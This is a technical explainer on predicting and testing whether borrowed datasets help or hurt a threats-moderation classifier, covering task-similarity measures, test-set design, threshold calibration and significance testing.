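With two candidate sources, a team can train a classifier on every combination. In the running example, that means four classifiers: one trained on threats alone, one with harassment added, one with violence added and one with both. Each further source doubles the number, so 20 sources give over a million combinations. Researchers have therefore looked for a task-similarity measure, a number that a team can compute before or early in training to predict which sources will help. The gradient cosine is one candidate, but not a very good one. Others compare the texts, the labels, a model's responses to the data, or the results of short training runs.

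### Comparing the texts

The simplest measures need no labels. A language model converts each message into an embedding, a list of numbers that is similar for messages with similar meanings. Researchers then calculate the distance between the average embeddings of the source and target data. Averages can hide a small but very relevant part of a large source, so some instead find the most similar source message for each target message and average those similarities.

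Another measure is the term D in the Ben-David bound, which a team can estimate by training a classifier to tell source messages from target messages. If the classifier mislabels a fraction e of a balanced test set, the usual estimate of D is 2(1 − 2e), which is 0 when the classifier does no better than guessing and 2 when it makes no errors.

The optimal-transport dataset distance is the smallest total difference that can be achieved by matching the items of one dataset to the items of the other. The difference between two items depends on both their texts and their labels. Because labels are compared using the texts that carry them, the distance depends mostly on content.

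These measures can rank sources in the wrong order. Suppose the company's harassment dataset comes from the same chat product as its threats data, and the company could also borrow long forum posts labelled under a threats policy almost identical to its own. A classifier would easily tell the forum posts from the threats chats, giving a D near 2, but would do little better than guessing when separating the harassment chats from the threats chats, so harassment would look like the better source. Yet the harassment dataset labels "you pathetic clown" harmful and the company's threats policy allows it, while the forum labels hardly conflict with the target labels. The optimal-transport distance would capture part of this conflict, because insults are in the harmful class of one dataset and the safe class of the other. But if insults are a small share of the permitted messages, they add little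 to the distance.

The labels in two widely used public datasets, PKU-SafeRLHF and Anthropic's HH-RLHF, are also easy to misread. Both datasets consist of pairs of chatbot responses, one marked "chosen" and the other "rejected". *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (Kumar, Smith and Yadav, 2026) points out that "chosen" in PKU-SafeRLHF means only the safer of the two, and its language-model judge rated 82.2% of the chosen responses unsafe. In HH-RLHF, "rejected" means less helpful, and the judge rated 87.2% of the rejected responses safe. By the judge's ratings, a team that read "chosen" as safe and "rejected" as harmful would mislabel most of the chosen responses in PKU-SafeRLHF and most of the rejected responses in HH-RLHF, however alike the conversations are.

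Measures that score individual examples also become less accurate when safe texts resemble unsafe ones. In *DATE-LM*, Jiao, Pan and colleagues (2025) hid fewer than 100 unsafe examples among 10,000 ordinary conversations and ranked them by similarity to other unsafe examples. When they measured similarity using the internal representations of an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, the ranking was almost perfect, with an average AUPRC of 0.989. When they added safe conversations that resemble the unsafe ones, such as refusals of harmful requests, the score fell to 0.585. The score of WildGuard, a classifier trained on safety labels, fell only from 0.827 to 0.817.

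### Adding labels and model responses

LEEP, a measure from 2020, does use the target labels. The team runs a classifier trained on the source over the target examples, without any further training, and works out how well its output predicts the target labels. Suppose a harassment classifier flags 60 of 100 target messages: all 20 threats and 40 insults. A flagged message is then a threat with probability 1/3, and an unflagged one with probability 0. The score is the average logarithm of the probability given to the correct label:

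(20 × ln(1/3) + 40 × ln(2/3) + 40 × ln(1)) / 100 = −0.38

Guessing from the base rate alone would give −0.50, so the harassment data looks useful.

LEEP may well be useful if threats get their own output. If every label in the harassment dataset were reversed, the source classifier would flag only the 40 polite messages, but the score would still be −0.38, because LEEP uses the target data to estimate how the source classifier's outputs relate to the target labels. Merging the reversed data with the target data under one harmful/safe label would give the classifier contradictory examples and make it much worse. LEEP is therefore better suited to separate heads, or to training on the source first and then the target, than to a merged label.

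LogME, a later measure, uses the source classifier's internal features instead of its output. It calculates how probable the target labels are under a simple linear model on those features, averaged over all the weights the model could have. The averaging makes it less likely that a lucky fit to a few target examples will produce a high score. Like LEEP, LogME fits a new link between features and labels, so it can't detect that the two policies define "harmful" differently.

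Task2Vec uses a fixed network to compute an embedding of each dataset. The embedding is a list of each weight's Fisher information, which measures how strongly a small change in that weight would change the network's predictions on the dataset. Similar datasets should have similar embeddings. But the calculation squares the gradients, which removes their signs, so two datasets with exactly reversed labels can get the same embedding.

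Extending this method to language models can cause a problem because teams often fine-tune them with LoRA, which leaves the original weights alone and adds the product of two small matrices, B and A. *Collaborative and Efficient Fine-tuning* (2026) notes that replacing B with BR and A with R⁻¹A, for any invertible matrix R, doesn't change the product. This replacement changes the Fisher-based embedding even though the fine-tuned model stays the same, so the paper proposes a similarity measure based on the adapters themselves.

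### Similarity between harm categories

Wang and colleagues, who developed STAND-Guard, compared task similarity with the change in F1 after training. They represented each moderation task as a binary vector showing which of eight harms it covers, then calculated the cosine similarity between vectors. F1 rose on tasks similar to the training tasks, but also on some dissimilar ones. On CallMeSexist, a sexism test they counted as dissimilar, it rose from 0.228 to 0.724.

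They interpret this as a sign that the training taught the guard something general. That may be true, but the ticks are a crude measure of similarity. The training data included a category for discrimination and stereotypes, so a sexism test wasn't very far from it, while the tasks listed as closely resembling the training data include irony detection. The taxonomy puts threats under illegal activities and harassment under unethical or unsafe actions. A threats task and a harassment task with one tick each would therefore have a similarity of zero, even though the two harms overlap in practice.

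This measure also can't explain STAND-Guard's results on threats. The threat tests from Jigsaw and Civil Comments have one tick each, presumably the same one, so they should be equally similar to the training data. Yet F1 rose on Jigsaw and fell on Civil Comments, probably in large part because the two tests have different shares of harmful items, which the ticks don't reflect. The four similar tasks that Wang and colleagues single out for large gains also had an F1 below 0.04 before training, so they had plenty of room to improve.

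The internal states of one language model suggest that many harms have a lot in common. Shah, Angeline and colleagues (2025), in *Death by a Thousand Directions*, trained 55 linear probes on the internal states of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. Each probe is a small classifier that separates one kind of harmful prompt, such as racial hate or employment scams, from ordinary instructions. Its weights define a direction in the model's representation, and prompts further along that direction score as more harmful. In all but one layer, a single direction accounted for at least 95% of the combined squared length of the 55 probe directions. If those 55 were equally long and equally far apart, the cosine between any two would be about 0.95.

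This fits the finding that a guard trained on some harms often detects others. But the probes only had to separate harmful prompts from ordinary ones, whereas a threats classifier that must allow insults has to separate one harm from another. At a cosine of 0.95 between the threats and harassment directions, the part of the threats direction that harassment doesn't share is still about 31% as long as the whole. Shah and colleagues also removed each probe's direction from the model's internal states and trained new probes, which were still accurate, so one direction doesn't capture everything the model represents about a harm.

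Some of the shared direction may also be unrelated to harm. Each probe learned from only 10 harmful prompts and 10 ordinary ones, so it could have picked up differences in style. Shah and colleagues found that the probes for weapons and data theft shared nine of their ten highest-scoring words, including "Halifax", "Fairfield" and "spokesman". The probes' accuracy also fell from an average of 0.90 on similar prompts to 0.65 on harmful requests and maths problems from other datasets. Style can't fully explain the shared direction, though, because steering the model along the main shared direction cut the success rate of one automated attack from 94% to 50%.

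Neither study tested whether similarity predicts transfer gain. Wang and colleagues compared one trained guard with the untouched model, and Shah and colleagues didn't train any probe on several harms at once. Testing a similarity measure would require choosing a target such as threats, training one classifier with added data from a similar source and another with the same amount from a dissimilar source, and comparing each with a classifier trained on the target alone.

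### Task affinity grouping

A more direct approach is to try a source briefly and see what happens to the target loss. Fifty, Amid and colleagues developed this idea in *Efficiently Identifying Task Groupings for Multi-Task Learning* (2021). They train one model on all the tasks, with shared layers and a head for each task. At some step of that training, suppose the loss on a batch of threats data is 0.50. The method updates the shared layers using only the harassment loss, leaves the threats head as it was, and calculates the threats loss again. If the loss is now 0.48, then

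affinity of harassment for threats = 1 − (loss after / loss before) = 1 − 0.48/0.50 = 0.04

A positive number means that the harassment update helped. The method then undoes the trial update, repeats the test for the other sources and carries on with normal training. At the end, it averages each source's affinity over the whole run. Here is an invented example with three sources:

| Source | Early | Middle | Late | Average |
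|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harassment | 0.04 | 0.01 | −0.02 | 0.01 |
| Violence | 0.02 | 0.03 | 0.01 | 0.02 |
| Fraud | 0.01 | −0.02 | −0.02 | −0.01 |

Harassment data has a positive average, although it hurts late in training. The company might do better to train on harassment data first and drop it later, but it couldn't learn this from the average alone.

The last step is to choose groups. The method scores each task in a group by averaging the other members' affinities for it. In a group with harassment and violence, threats would score (0.01 + 0.02)/2 = 0.015. The method then picks the set of groups with the highest total score, subject to a limit on the number of models. This makes sense for dividing many tasks among a few models, but with a single target the rule would always choose only the best source, because an average can't exceed its largest member. The company would instead have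 to set a threshold and keep every source above it.

Training a model on every possible group of nine tasks would take 2⁹ − 1 = 511 runs. Task affinity grouping takes one run, plus the trial updates, to measure the affinities, and then one run for each chosen group. Its choices of partner task correlated well with the best partners (0.93), but for one task it chose the worst partner available. The groups also changed with the learning rate.

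For a very small step, a source's affinity has the same sign as its gradient cosine with the target. Affinity measured with a trial step of realistic size improves on the cosine because it also reflects the lengths of the updates and the curvature of the loss. But it still measures the immediate effect on a batch of training data, so Jiang and colleagues' objection to one-step estimates also applies.

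Thakur, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Efficient Task Grouping Through Sample-wise Optimisation Landscape Analysis*, measure affinity without training a shared model. They start from random weights, take one update for each task on the same example, and measure how far apart the updated weights are. They report that this finds groups about five times faster than earlier methods, with comparable results. However, their proof that close weights are desirable covers only the training loss. The method also needs every example to have a label for every task, and the company's harassment messages have no labels for threats.

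### Surrogate models

Two sources may each help alone but add little when combined, or one may hurt only when another is present. Averages of one-source affinities can't represent these interactions. *Identification of Negative Transfers in Multitask Learning Using Surrogate Models* (Li, Nguyen and Zhang, 2023) instead trains on random combinations of sources and fits a simple formula to the results.

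They draw random subsets of a fixed size, train a model on each subset together with the target, and record the loss on target validation data. A linear regression then gives each source a relevance score, so that the scores in a subset add up as closely as possible to that subset's loss. Suppose the company tries all three pairs of sources and gets these losses:

- harassment and violence: 0.40
- harassment and fraud: 0.50
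- violence and fraud: 0.46

The fitted scores are 0.22 for harassment, 0.18 for violence and 0.28 for fraud. Lower is better, so violence is the most useful source. Three sources are too few for this method to save any work, but 50 sources form over two million combinations of five, and the fitted scores can predict the loss for combinations that nobody has trained a model on. The formula has no constant term, so its sums are comparable only between subsets of the same size. Li and colleagues then keep every source with a score below a threshold, which they choose using validation data.

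In the experiments, eight training runs per source were enough, or 400 runs for 50 sources. With six or more sources, this takes fewer runs than trying every combination (48 against 64 for six sources). Shorter runs save more time. On one dataset, training on 40% of the data for 20% of the usual time cut the total from 38 hours to 2.9, and F1 fell only from 61.2 to 60.8.

The predictions were fairly accurate, with an average rank correlation of 0.8 between predicted and actual results across 16 target tasks. On four targets from US census data, where each of 51 regions served as a task, the method predicted whether a combination would help or hurt with an F1 of 0.82. Li and colleagues report that this is about four times the F1 of methods that combine one-source affinities.

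Li and colleagues' most relevant experiment for safety classifiers uses sources that share the same texts and differ only in their labels. Each source is an automatic rule that labels a pool of texts, often wrongly. The target is the correct label, which is available only for a validation set. A measure that compared only the texts would give all these sources the same score. The table gives F1 for CDR and accuracy for the other datasets, in percent. For a fair comparison, Li and colleagues applied a threshold to the task affinities as well.

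| Dataset | Sources | All sources | Chosen by task affinity | Chosen by surrogate model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| YouTube | 10 | 94.7 | 95.2 | 97.5 |
| Chemprot | 26 | 53.4 | 53.7 | 57.5 |
| CDR | 33 | 58.2 | 59.3 | 61.2 |
| TREC | 68 | 64.1 | 77.5 | 81.8 |
| SemEval | 164 | 89.0 | 89.1 | 93.5 |

On SemEval, the surrogate method typically kept about 160 of the 164 sources, so a few bad ones may have caused most of the damage. The sources it kept tended to have more accurate labels. These datasets have no target-only baseline, so the results show that choosing sources beats using them all, but not whether borrowing beats training on the validation labels. In a separate test on language tasks with BERT, which had that baseline, the method usually kept only three or four of 24 sources, and using them beat target-only training by 5.5% on average.

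The method depends on a good validation set. Li and colleagues found that the set didn't have to be large, and used 178 examples for SemEval. But threats are rare, and the company might have only 50 to spare for validation. If recall were 80%, its standard error would be nearly six percentage points. Every run uses the same 50 threats, so training on more subsets wouldn't remove that error.

*Scalable Multitask Learning Using Gradient-based Estimation of Task Affinity* replaces most of the training runs with a calculation. Its method, Grad-TAG, trains one base model on all the tasks, then uses gradients to estimate the loss for any combination of them. The tests include instruction fine-tuning of language models, where repeated training takes a lot of compute.

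### How well the measures predict transfer

Surrogate models do well partly because they use measured outcomes from a sample of combinations. Measures that need less computation have a weaker record. Azorin, Gallo and colleagues (2023), in *It's a Match!*, tested six of them on Taskonomy, a collection of computer-vision tasks, including distance in a hand-made tree of tasks, similarity of internal representations, gradient cosine and the trial updates from task affinity grouping. They trained models on every pair of tasks to find the true gains, then checked whether each measure predicted the size of the gain, ranked the partners correctly or at least identified the best one. They concluded that the measures don't correlate well with actual performance, though some are more informative than others.

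One reason is that transfer between two tasks also depends on the amount of data and the size of the model. Azorin and colleagues cite earlier experiments on the same collection in which changing only one of these could make a pair of tasks go from helping each other to hurting each other. A measure that ignores both factors can't predict such a reversal. De Silva and colleagues' image experiments also showed that transfer depends on the amount of source data.

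Transfer can also differ by direction. Threats data might help a harassment classifier, because most threats also break the harassment policy, while harassment data might hurt a threats classifier. Embedding distance and gradient cosine are symmetric, so they can't capture this difference. Recent studies of fine-tuning measure each direction separately. *Donors and Recipients* (2025) scores each task and language on how much it helps others and how much others help it. It also reports a harm rate, the share of targets that lose at least one percentage point. *Understanding Task Transfer in Vision-Language Models* (2025) adds a measure of malleability, meaning how much performance on a target changes, for better or worse, when a model trains on other tasks.

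Another approach is to learn the relationship between similarity and gain from past results. *Task Grouping for Automated Multi-Task Machine Learning via Task Affinity Prediction* (2023) trains a predictor on many features of each pair of tasks, such as the spread of their labels and the shape of their learning curves. *Ensemble Prediction of Task Affinity for Efficient Multi-Task Learning* combines learned predictors with gradient-based affinity. These methods need a supply of task pairs with known gains, which a company with one new policy and two old datasets doesn't have.

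Jiao and colleagues found that choosing fine-tuning data by similarity of meaning helped somewhat. They ranked a large, mixed collection of instructions by similarity to examples from a target test, trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on the top-ranked ones and measured its accuracy on that test. The target tests covered general knowledge (MMLU), school mathematics (GSM8K) and difficult reasoning tasks (BBH).

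| Selection method | MMLU | GSM8K | BBH |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random, average of three draws | 60.2 | 59.6 | 65.6 |
| Similar internal representations | 61.2 | 59.2 | 65.9 |
| The same, weighted | 62.4 | 59.6 | 66.9 |
| Similar gradients | 58.4 | 57.8 | 65.5 |
| LESS, a refined gradient method | 60.0 | 59.5 | 64.2 |

The weighted representations did best, but only by about two points on MMLU and one on BBH, while random draws differed from each other by up to 1.5 points. Selecting data by gradients took more computation and did worse than the random average on every test. Jiao and colleagues didn't add the selected data to a labelled target set, so the gains are not strictly transfer gains.

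The training data most similar to the target task can be less useful than other data. *Mathematical Transfer in LLMs Follows Reasoning Approach More Than Topic* (2026) compares training problems that share the target's topic with problems that share its solution method. The same-topic problems were closer to the target in text (average nearest-neighbour similarity of 0.739, against 0.705 for the same-method problems). But the same-method problems helped more, and their advantage grew as the training set went from 150 to 450 examples. The result comes from one training run per setting, but it covers five models. For safety classifiers, harassment and threats data from the same chat product would share a topic, and the nearest equivalent to a shared solution method would be a shared labelling rule.

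Greater similarity inside the model can even accompany greater performance loss. *Decoupling Internal Representational Changes and Causal Importance in Fine-Tuned Large Language Models* (2026) covers 24 pairs of very different tasks, such as sentiment analysis and translation. The researchers identified the internal components that mattered most for each task, fine-tuned a model on one task and tested it on the other. In all three models they tried, pairs that shared more components tended to lose more performance. Freezing the shared components during fine-tuning recovered part of the loss, which suggests that changes to those components caused some of it. Because the fine-tuning used no data from the second task, this loss is forgetting rather than an effect of pooling data. If a company fine-tuned its harassment classifier on threats alone, the classifier could likewise get worse at detecting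 harassment, even though the two tasks are similar.

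## How to test for damage before deploying a monitor

A quick similarity measure can suggest which source to try first, but the company has to train classifiers to find out whether a source damages threat detection. With only two sources, training is easier than choosing suitable test messages and sensible thresholds. A mistake in either choice can hide real damage or suggest damage where there is none. Published experiments support many of the steps below, but none tested the whole procedure.

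### Relabelling a sample of each source

Schöpke-Gonzalez, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Using Off-the-Shelf Harmful Content Detection Models*, warn that a model may not detect the concept it is advertised as detecting. Their decision tree for teams that want to reuse a model includes checking how its developers defined the concept and designed the annotation task. The same checks make sense for a borrowed dataset. For harassment data, a team could check whether annotators saw single messages or whole conversations, whether they could give a message more than one label, and whether they counted conditional threats.

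The company should then have annotators relabel a sample under the threats policy, for instance 200 messages that the harassment dataset labels harmful and 300 that it labels safe. Suppose 170 of the 200 are insults that the threats policy allows. The conflict rate among harmful labels is then 85%, give or take 5 points. If none of the 300 safe messages is a threat, the conflict rate among safe labels is probably below 1%.

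Two annotators should label each item independently, so that the company can compare how well they agree with each other and how well they agree with the old labels. Nahin and colleagues did this for 100 videos that their data filter had kept. They measured agreement with Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance and equals 1 when agreement is perfect. The two annotators had a kappa of 0.89 with each other, and 0.87 and 0.86 with the dataset's labels, so those labels were about as reliable as a person's. If the company's annotators agree closely with each other but not with the old labels, then either the old policy was different or the original annotators were careless, and both are reasons to relabel.

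### Building the test set

All the test messages should come from the company's own product. If the company tested on a random tenth of the pooled data, 98% of the test would be source data with source labels. A test drawn from the same datasets as the training data can also be too easy. In *When Benchmarks Lie*, Fomin (2026) used 18 datasets to train probes that detect attacks from a language model's internal activations. With Llama-3.1-8B, the AUC was 0.996 on held-out items from the training datasets but 0.912 on datasets left out of training. AUC is the probability that a randomly chosen harmful item scores higher than a randomly chosen safe one, so 0.5 is chance. Across four models, the gap ranged from 8.0 to 16.5 points.

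A likely reason is that a classifier could tell which dataset an item came from 96.6% of the time. Most of the datasets contained only attacks or only harmless prompts, so recognising the dataset was often enough to determine the label. The company has the same problem if its harmful examples come mainly from forums and its safe ones from chats.

The company also needs to test the monitor on matched pairs of a violation and a permitted message that are as alike as possible, because few ordinary target messages are close to the decision boundary. For example, it could pair "Say that again and I'll break your jaw" with "Say that again and I'll block you". In *False Sense of Security*, Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025) used a language model to turn harmful requests into harmless ones with the same structure, such as a question about making bread instead of a bomb. Probes that were at least 98%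 accurate on ordinary test items classified only 8% to 37% of these harmless versions correctly.

To create pairs of harmful and harmless requests, Wu and Wei (2026), in *Scaling Laws for Safety Probes*, had a language model rewrite each harmful request the way a real person might type it and write a harmless twin that kept as many of its words as possible. For example, a request about printing "twenty pound notes" became one about printing "stage money". They also tracked words, such as "never", that kept appearing on only one side, and made later pairs use them on the other.

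The company can check its own pairs by training a simple word-count classifier on some of them and testing it on the rest. A score well above chance means individual words still predict the label. Both halves of a pair have to be in the same set, or the classifier will be tested on texts whose counterparts it saw in training.

The finished test set could contain the 200 threats, 10,000 random messages from live traffic, a few hundred insults, news reports and pieces of violent fiction, and at least 100 matched pairs. The company should report results on each part separately. The random messages can be used to estimate the false-positive rate in use. The pairs can expose errors near the boundary, but they don't measure how common those errors are in use. If the classifier takes the policy as input, the company should also test whether deleting the violated rule changes the verdict.

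### Training with and without each source

With two sources, four versions of the classifier cover every combination: threats only, threats with each source alone, and threats with both sources. The versions should differ only in their source data. The company has only 200 threats, so it could use five-fold cross-validation, dividing its messages into five parts and testing on each part a classifier trained on the other four. Doing this for all four versions with three random seeds takes 60 training runs.

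Invented results might look like this, with recall measured at a false-positive rate of 1%:

| Training data | Recall on threats |
|---|---|
| Threats only | 80% |
| Threats, harassment and violence | 74% |
| Threats and violence | 82% |
| Threats and harassment | 73% |
| Threats and a tenth of both sources | 81% |

The harassment data seems to be causing the damage, but only in large amounts, like some of the sources in De Silva and colleagues' image experiments. The company should test at least three amounts of it, such as 500, 5,000 and 50,000 items. It could instead keep all the items and give them less weight in training, which preserves more variety than removing some.

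With more sources, removing one at a time can miss the problem. Suppose the company also borrowed a hate-speech dataset that labels insults harmful. If it removed only the harassment data, the classifier would still learn the same mistake from the hate-speech data, and vice versa. Recall would hardly change in either case, so neither source would appear to cause the damage. Adding each source by itself to the target data would reveal it. Running both the removal and addition tests on n sources takes at most 2n + 2 versions of the classifier. If that is too many, task affinity grouping could help choose which sources to test first.

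### Setting thresholds on target traffic

Two versions of the monitor are comparable only at the same false-positive rate. For a rate of 1%, the company scores a large sample of safe messages with each version and sets that version's threshold at the 99th percentile of its scores. A random sample needs hardly any labelling, because at the 0.017% threat rate used earlier, 10,000 messages contain about two threats, too few to affect the threshold much. The messages used to set the thresholds must be separate from the training data and from the 10,000 messages in the test set.

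A curated set of harmless prompts is a poor substitute for live traffic. Tehabsim, Al-Housani and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond AUROC*, set thresholds for jailbreak detectors to flag 5% of prompts from Dolly, a collection of written instructions. On harmless prompts from real chatbot users, one detector flagged 11.6% to 27.2%, depending on the language model it monitored. The same happens with images. In *Prompt-Induced Score Variance in Zero-Shot Binary Vision-Language Safety Classification* (2026), thresholds chosen for a 5% target gave false-positive rates of 5.1% and 6.0% on the test half of the same benchmark, but 19.5% and 17.4% on another.

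Traffic can also vary within one product. *Gate AI* (2026), a method for evaluating security classifiers, suggests setting one threshold for all the data, then setting one for each source at the same false-positive rate, and measuring how widely the per-source thresholds differ. The company could do this for private messages and public comments. If the thresholds differ widely, a single threshold would flag too much in one place and too little in the other.

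A classifier can also score well overall while missing most violations of one kind. Tehabsim and colleagues found detectors with a high AUC that caught few attacks of a particular type at strict thresholds. So the company should report recall separately for direct and conditional threats, if it has enough examples of each.

### How large a difference the test can detect

With 100 threats in the test set and a recall of 80%, the standard error is √(0.8 × 0.2 / 100) = 0.04. The 95% interval extends about 8 points either way (1.96 standard errors), so a loss of 6 points could easily be chance. With 200 threats, the interval still extends 5.5 points either way.

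Comparing the two versions on the same threats is more sensitive. Suppose the counts for the 200 threats are:

| | Pooled version catches | Pooled version misses |
|---|---|---|
| Target-only version catches | 142 | 18 |
| Target-only version misses | 6 | 34 |

With pooling, the classifier misses 18 threats it previously caught and catches 6 it previously missed, so recall falls by 6 points, from 160 to 148 out of 200. The other 176 threats don't help show which version is better, because both versions catch them or both miss them. If the versions were equally good, each of the 24 threats on which they differ would be equally likely to favor either one. The probability that 6 or fewer would favor pooling is 1.1%, and doubling it to allow for a difference in either direction gives p ≈ 0.02. This is the exact form of McNemar's test. The 95% interval for the loss runs from about 1 to 11 points,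 so the damage is probably real but could be small.

If the company ignored the pairing and treated the results as two separate samples of 200, p would be about 0.15, and the same loss would look like noise.

The test assumes that the 200 results are independent, but the models in cross-validation share much of their training data, so the true uncertainty is somewhat larger. The company should also repeat the comparison for each seed, although extra seeds can't make up for a small test set. If the pooled classifier catches fewer threats than the unpooled one with one seed and more with another, training is too unstable to support a conclusion from one run.

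If a classifier flags none of n safe items, the 95% upper limit on its false-positive rate is about 3/n. No false positives in 300 safe items therefore means the rate is probably below 1%, but a monitor with a 1% rate would still wrongly flag 10,000 of every million safe messages. Showing with the same confidence that the rate is below 0.1% takes about 3,000 safe items with no false positives.

The threshold has its own sampling error. If the company sets it with 900 permitted messages, a 1% rate depends on only nine of them, and the true rate could easily be from 0.4% to 1.7%. With 10,000 messages, the true rate would usually be between 0.8% and 1.2%.

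Trying many versions also makes it easier to pick one that looks better only by chance. If ten versions are equally good but their measured recall varies by chance with a standard deviation of 2 points, the highest-scoring one will look about 3 points better than average. The company should choose a version using one set of threats and confirm the result on threats it hasn't used before. If it has none left, it can collect new ones while the old monitor is still running.

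### A shifted threshold or a blurred boundary

Borrowed data can change the scores without making the classifier worse at telling threats from permitted messages. Suppose a classifier trained only on target data gives permitted messages an average score of 0 and threats an average of 3.17. Both sets of scores are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1. A threshold of 2.33 then gives a false-positive rate of 1% and a recall of 80%.

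In one case, pooling raises every score by 1. At the old threshold, the false-positive rate rises from 1% to 9% and recall rises from 80% to 97%. Raising the threshold by 1, to 3.33, restores the original rates because pooling didn't change how the messages were ranked.

In another case, pooling lowers the average score for threats to 2.97 and leaves the scores for permitted messages unchanged. Recall at a 1% false-positive rate falls to 74%. The company can bring recall back to 80% by lowering the threshold to 2.13, but the false-positive rate then rises to about 1.7%, which means nearly 7,000 more wrong flags in every million messages. The classifier now separates threats from permitted messages less well, and moving the threshold can only reduce missed threats by adding wrong flags, or the reverse.

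The test is to recalibrate both versions on the same target traffic and see how much of the loss remains. Any loss that disappears came from the threshold.

Sadhu, Sengupta and colleagues (2026), in *What Do Compliance Detectors Read?*, recalibrated several guards on cases of possible regulatory violations, such as keeping personal data for too long. Choosing a new threshold from ten labelled pairs raised Qwen3Guard's F1 from 0.158 to 0.804, so most of its failure came from the original threshold. Llama Guard 3 rose from 0.265 to 0.580. If half the cases were violations, as the paired data suggest, flagging every case would score higher (0.667). Llama Guard 3 was also worse at ranking violations above non-violations (AUC 0.749, against 0.908 for Qwen3Guard).

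Both problems appear in Tsatsos (2026), *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation*. Tsatsos trained probes for four language models on XSTest, which contains harmful prompts and harmless ones with alarming words. At a threshold that caught 90% of the harmful XSTest prompts, the probes caught only 19% to 34% of the toxic prompts in the OR-Bench benchmark. At their lower default threshold, they caught 59% to 81% of the toxic prompts but also flagged 29% to 42% of harmless prompts that sounded dangerous. The AUC was 0.88 to 0.93 on XSTest and 0.67 to 0.84 on OR-Bench, so no new threshold could have recovered the whole loss.

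Some of the shift may come from overfitting. The probes had trained on all the XSTest prompts, and if Tsatsos set the threshold with those probes, the prompts' scores were probably too extreme. This is another reason to set thresholds on messages the classifier hasn't trained on. Replacing the language model under a probe with a fine-tuned successor mattered much less than changing the dataset, and changed the AUC on XSTest by at most 0.027.

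*The Entanglement Wall* (Schwarz, 2026) gives the clearest example of a boundary problem that recalibration does not fix. Schwarz trained a probe for each of five language models on 100 plainly harmful requests and 100 ordinary instructions. On other broad test data, the probes had an AUC between 0.996 and 0.999. Schwarz then tested them on 70 matched pairs, each with a harmful request and a legitimate one on the same topic, such as deploying malware and analysing it after an attack. The AUC fell to between 0.701 and 0.860. At their original thresholds, the probes caught 66 to 70 of the 70 harmful requests but also flagged 48 to 69 of the 70 legitimate ones.

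Schwarz then chose new thresholds on some pairs and tested them on others. The average of the miss rate and the false-positive rate was still between 23% and 33%, compared with 50% for guessing. Yet within each pair, the probes scored the harmful request above the legitimate one 83% to 93% of the time. This can happen because scores also depend on the topic. If one pair scores 5 for the harmful request and 4 for the legitimate one, and another pair scores 3 and 2, both pairs are ranked correctly, but no single threshold separates the harmful requests from the legitimate ones.

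For three of the models, Schwarz also trained classifiers directly on matched pairs. These classifiers averaged only 4% to 11% error on other pairs, so the models' activations contained enough information to draw the boundary. Wording may explain part of this success, because a word-count classifier trained on the pairs reached an AUC of 0.955. Another experiment fitted probes to about 3,000 requests from 24 harmful and 19 harmless categories. After recalibration on matched pairs, the best method averaged 7% to 9% error, though it also processed the activations differently. Both results suggest that the company should borrow harmless examples that resemble violations.

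None of these probes was trained on a mixture of source and target data, so the experiment doesn't measure negative transfer. Language models also drafted the pairs, one person labelled them, and only three of the five probes met all of Schwarz's preset criteria for a persistent boundary problem. But the experiment is good evidence for including matched pairs in the test. The probes flagged at most 1.2% of the harmless prompts in XSTest, so a company that tested only on those prompts would have thought the false-positive rate was excellent.

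### Finding the harmful items

If removing the harassment data improves the classifier, the cause may be a few thousand messages out of a large and otherwise useful dataset. An influence estimate scores each training item by how much it helps or hurts on validation items. TracIn, the method that Nahin and colleagues used, multiplies two gradients:

influence of item i on item j = (gradient of the loss on i) · (gradient of the loss on j)

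A positive value means that a small training step on i lowers the loss on j. Suppose a model has two weights, and a borrowed insult labelled harmful has the gradient (−2, −1). A threat in the validation set has the gradient (−1, −2), and a permitted insult has (2, 1). The borrowed insult's influence is 2 + 2 = 4 on the threat and −4 − 1 = −5 on the permitted insult, so a small training step on it lowers the loss on the threat but raises the loss on the permitted insult.

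Nahin and colleagues first fine-tuned a model with 2 billion parameters on their video safety data, then used gradients from its last layer to estimate the influence of every training video on 644 validation videos. They kept a training video only if its average influence was positive on validation videos of the same class and not negative over the whole validation set.

These rules could miss the company's main problem if applied unchanged. The borrowed insult passes the first rule because it helps with threats, which have the same harmful label. Whether it passes the second depends on the mix of validation messages. With 50 threats, 50 permitted insults and 400 messages on which it has no influence, the average is (50 × 4 − 50 × 5)/500 = −0.1, and the filter discards it. With only 10 permitted insults, the average is +0.33, and the filter keeps it. The company should therefore calculate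 the average for permitted insults separately.

The filter raised the full SafeLens system's average accuracy across classes from 73.9% to 76.7% on a separate test set. The filtered data also beat a random subset with the same size and class mix by 3.7 points, so the gain didn't come merely from using less data. However, the test set has only 26 to 145 videos per class. Each accuracy figure has a standard error of about 2 points from the choice of videos, so the true gain could be much smaller.

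Influence estimates also have the weaknesses of other gradient measures, and the filter can discard correctly labelled items. It would be safer for the company to have annotators read the few hundred borrowed messages with the worst scores and relabel those that conflict with the threats policy. The validation messages for this step have to be separate from the final test set, or the company will be choosing training data to suit its own test.

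### Choosing a remedy

The right remedy depends on what the relabelled sample, the training comparison and the recalibration reveal.

| Finding | Remedy | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| The loss disappears after recalibration | Keep the classifier and change its threshold | Direct tests on several guards and detectors |
| Many old labels contradict the new policy | Relabel or drop those items | Nahin and colleagues' filter gives partial support |
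| The old labels leave out some threats | Mask the missing labels | Ovalle and colleagues used it but report no controlled comparison |
| The loss appears only with a lot of source data | Use less of it or lower its weight | Controlled experiments, but on images and metals |
| One classifier must apply policies that disagree | Add the policy text and matched examples | Song and colleagues' tests on images |
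| The loss remains after these changes | Train a specialist | Mixed results from Mo and colleagues |

Matching each finding to a remedy is mostly inference. No experiment in the table started with a damaged safety classifier, diagnosed the cause and then compared the recommended remedy with the others.

Changing the threshold takes almost no effort, so the company should try it first. If some loss remains, lowering the weight of the source data takes only a few more training runs. Fomin found that reweighting examples didn't close the gap on unfamiliar datasets, but those classifiers had no training data from the datasets they were tested on. A company with labelled target messages is in a better position, because giving those messages extra weight directly favours the right policy.

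Relabelling takes more work but may help more. An insult labelled harmful teaches the threats classifier to flag insults, but relabelling it as safe turns it into the kind of difficult harmless example that Schwarz's probes lacked. The company could relabel only some of the source messages, starting with those that the target-only and pooled versions classify differently.

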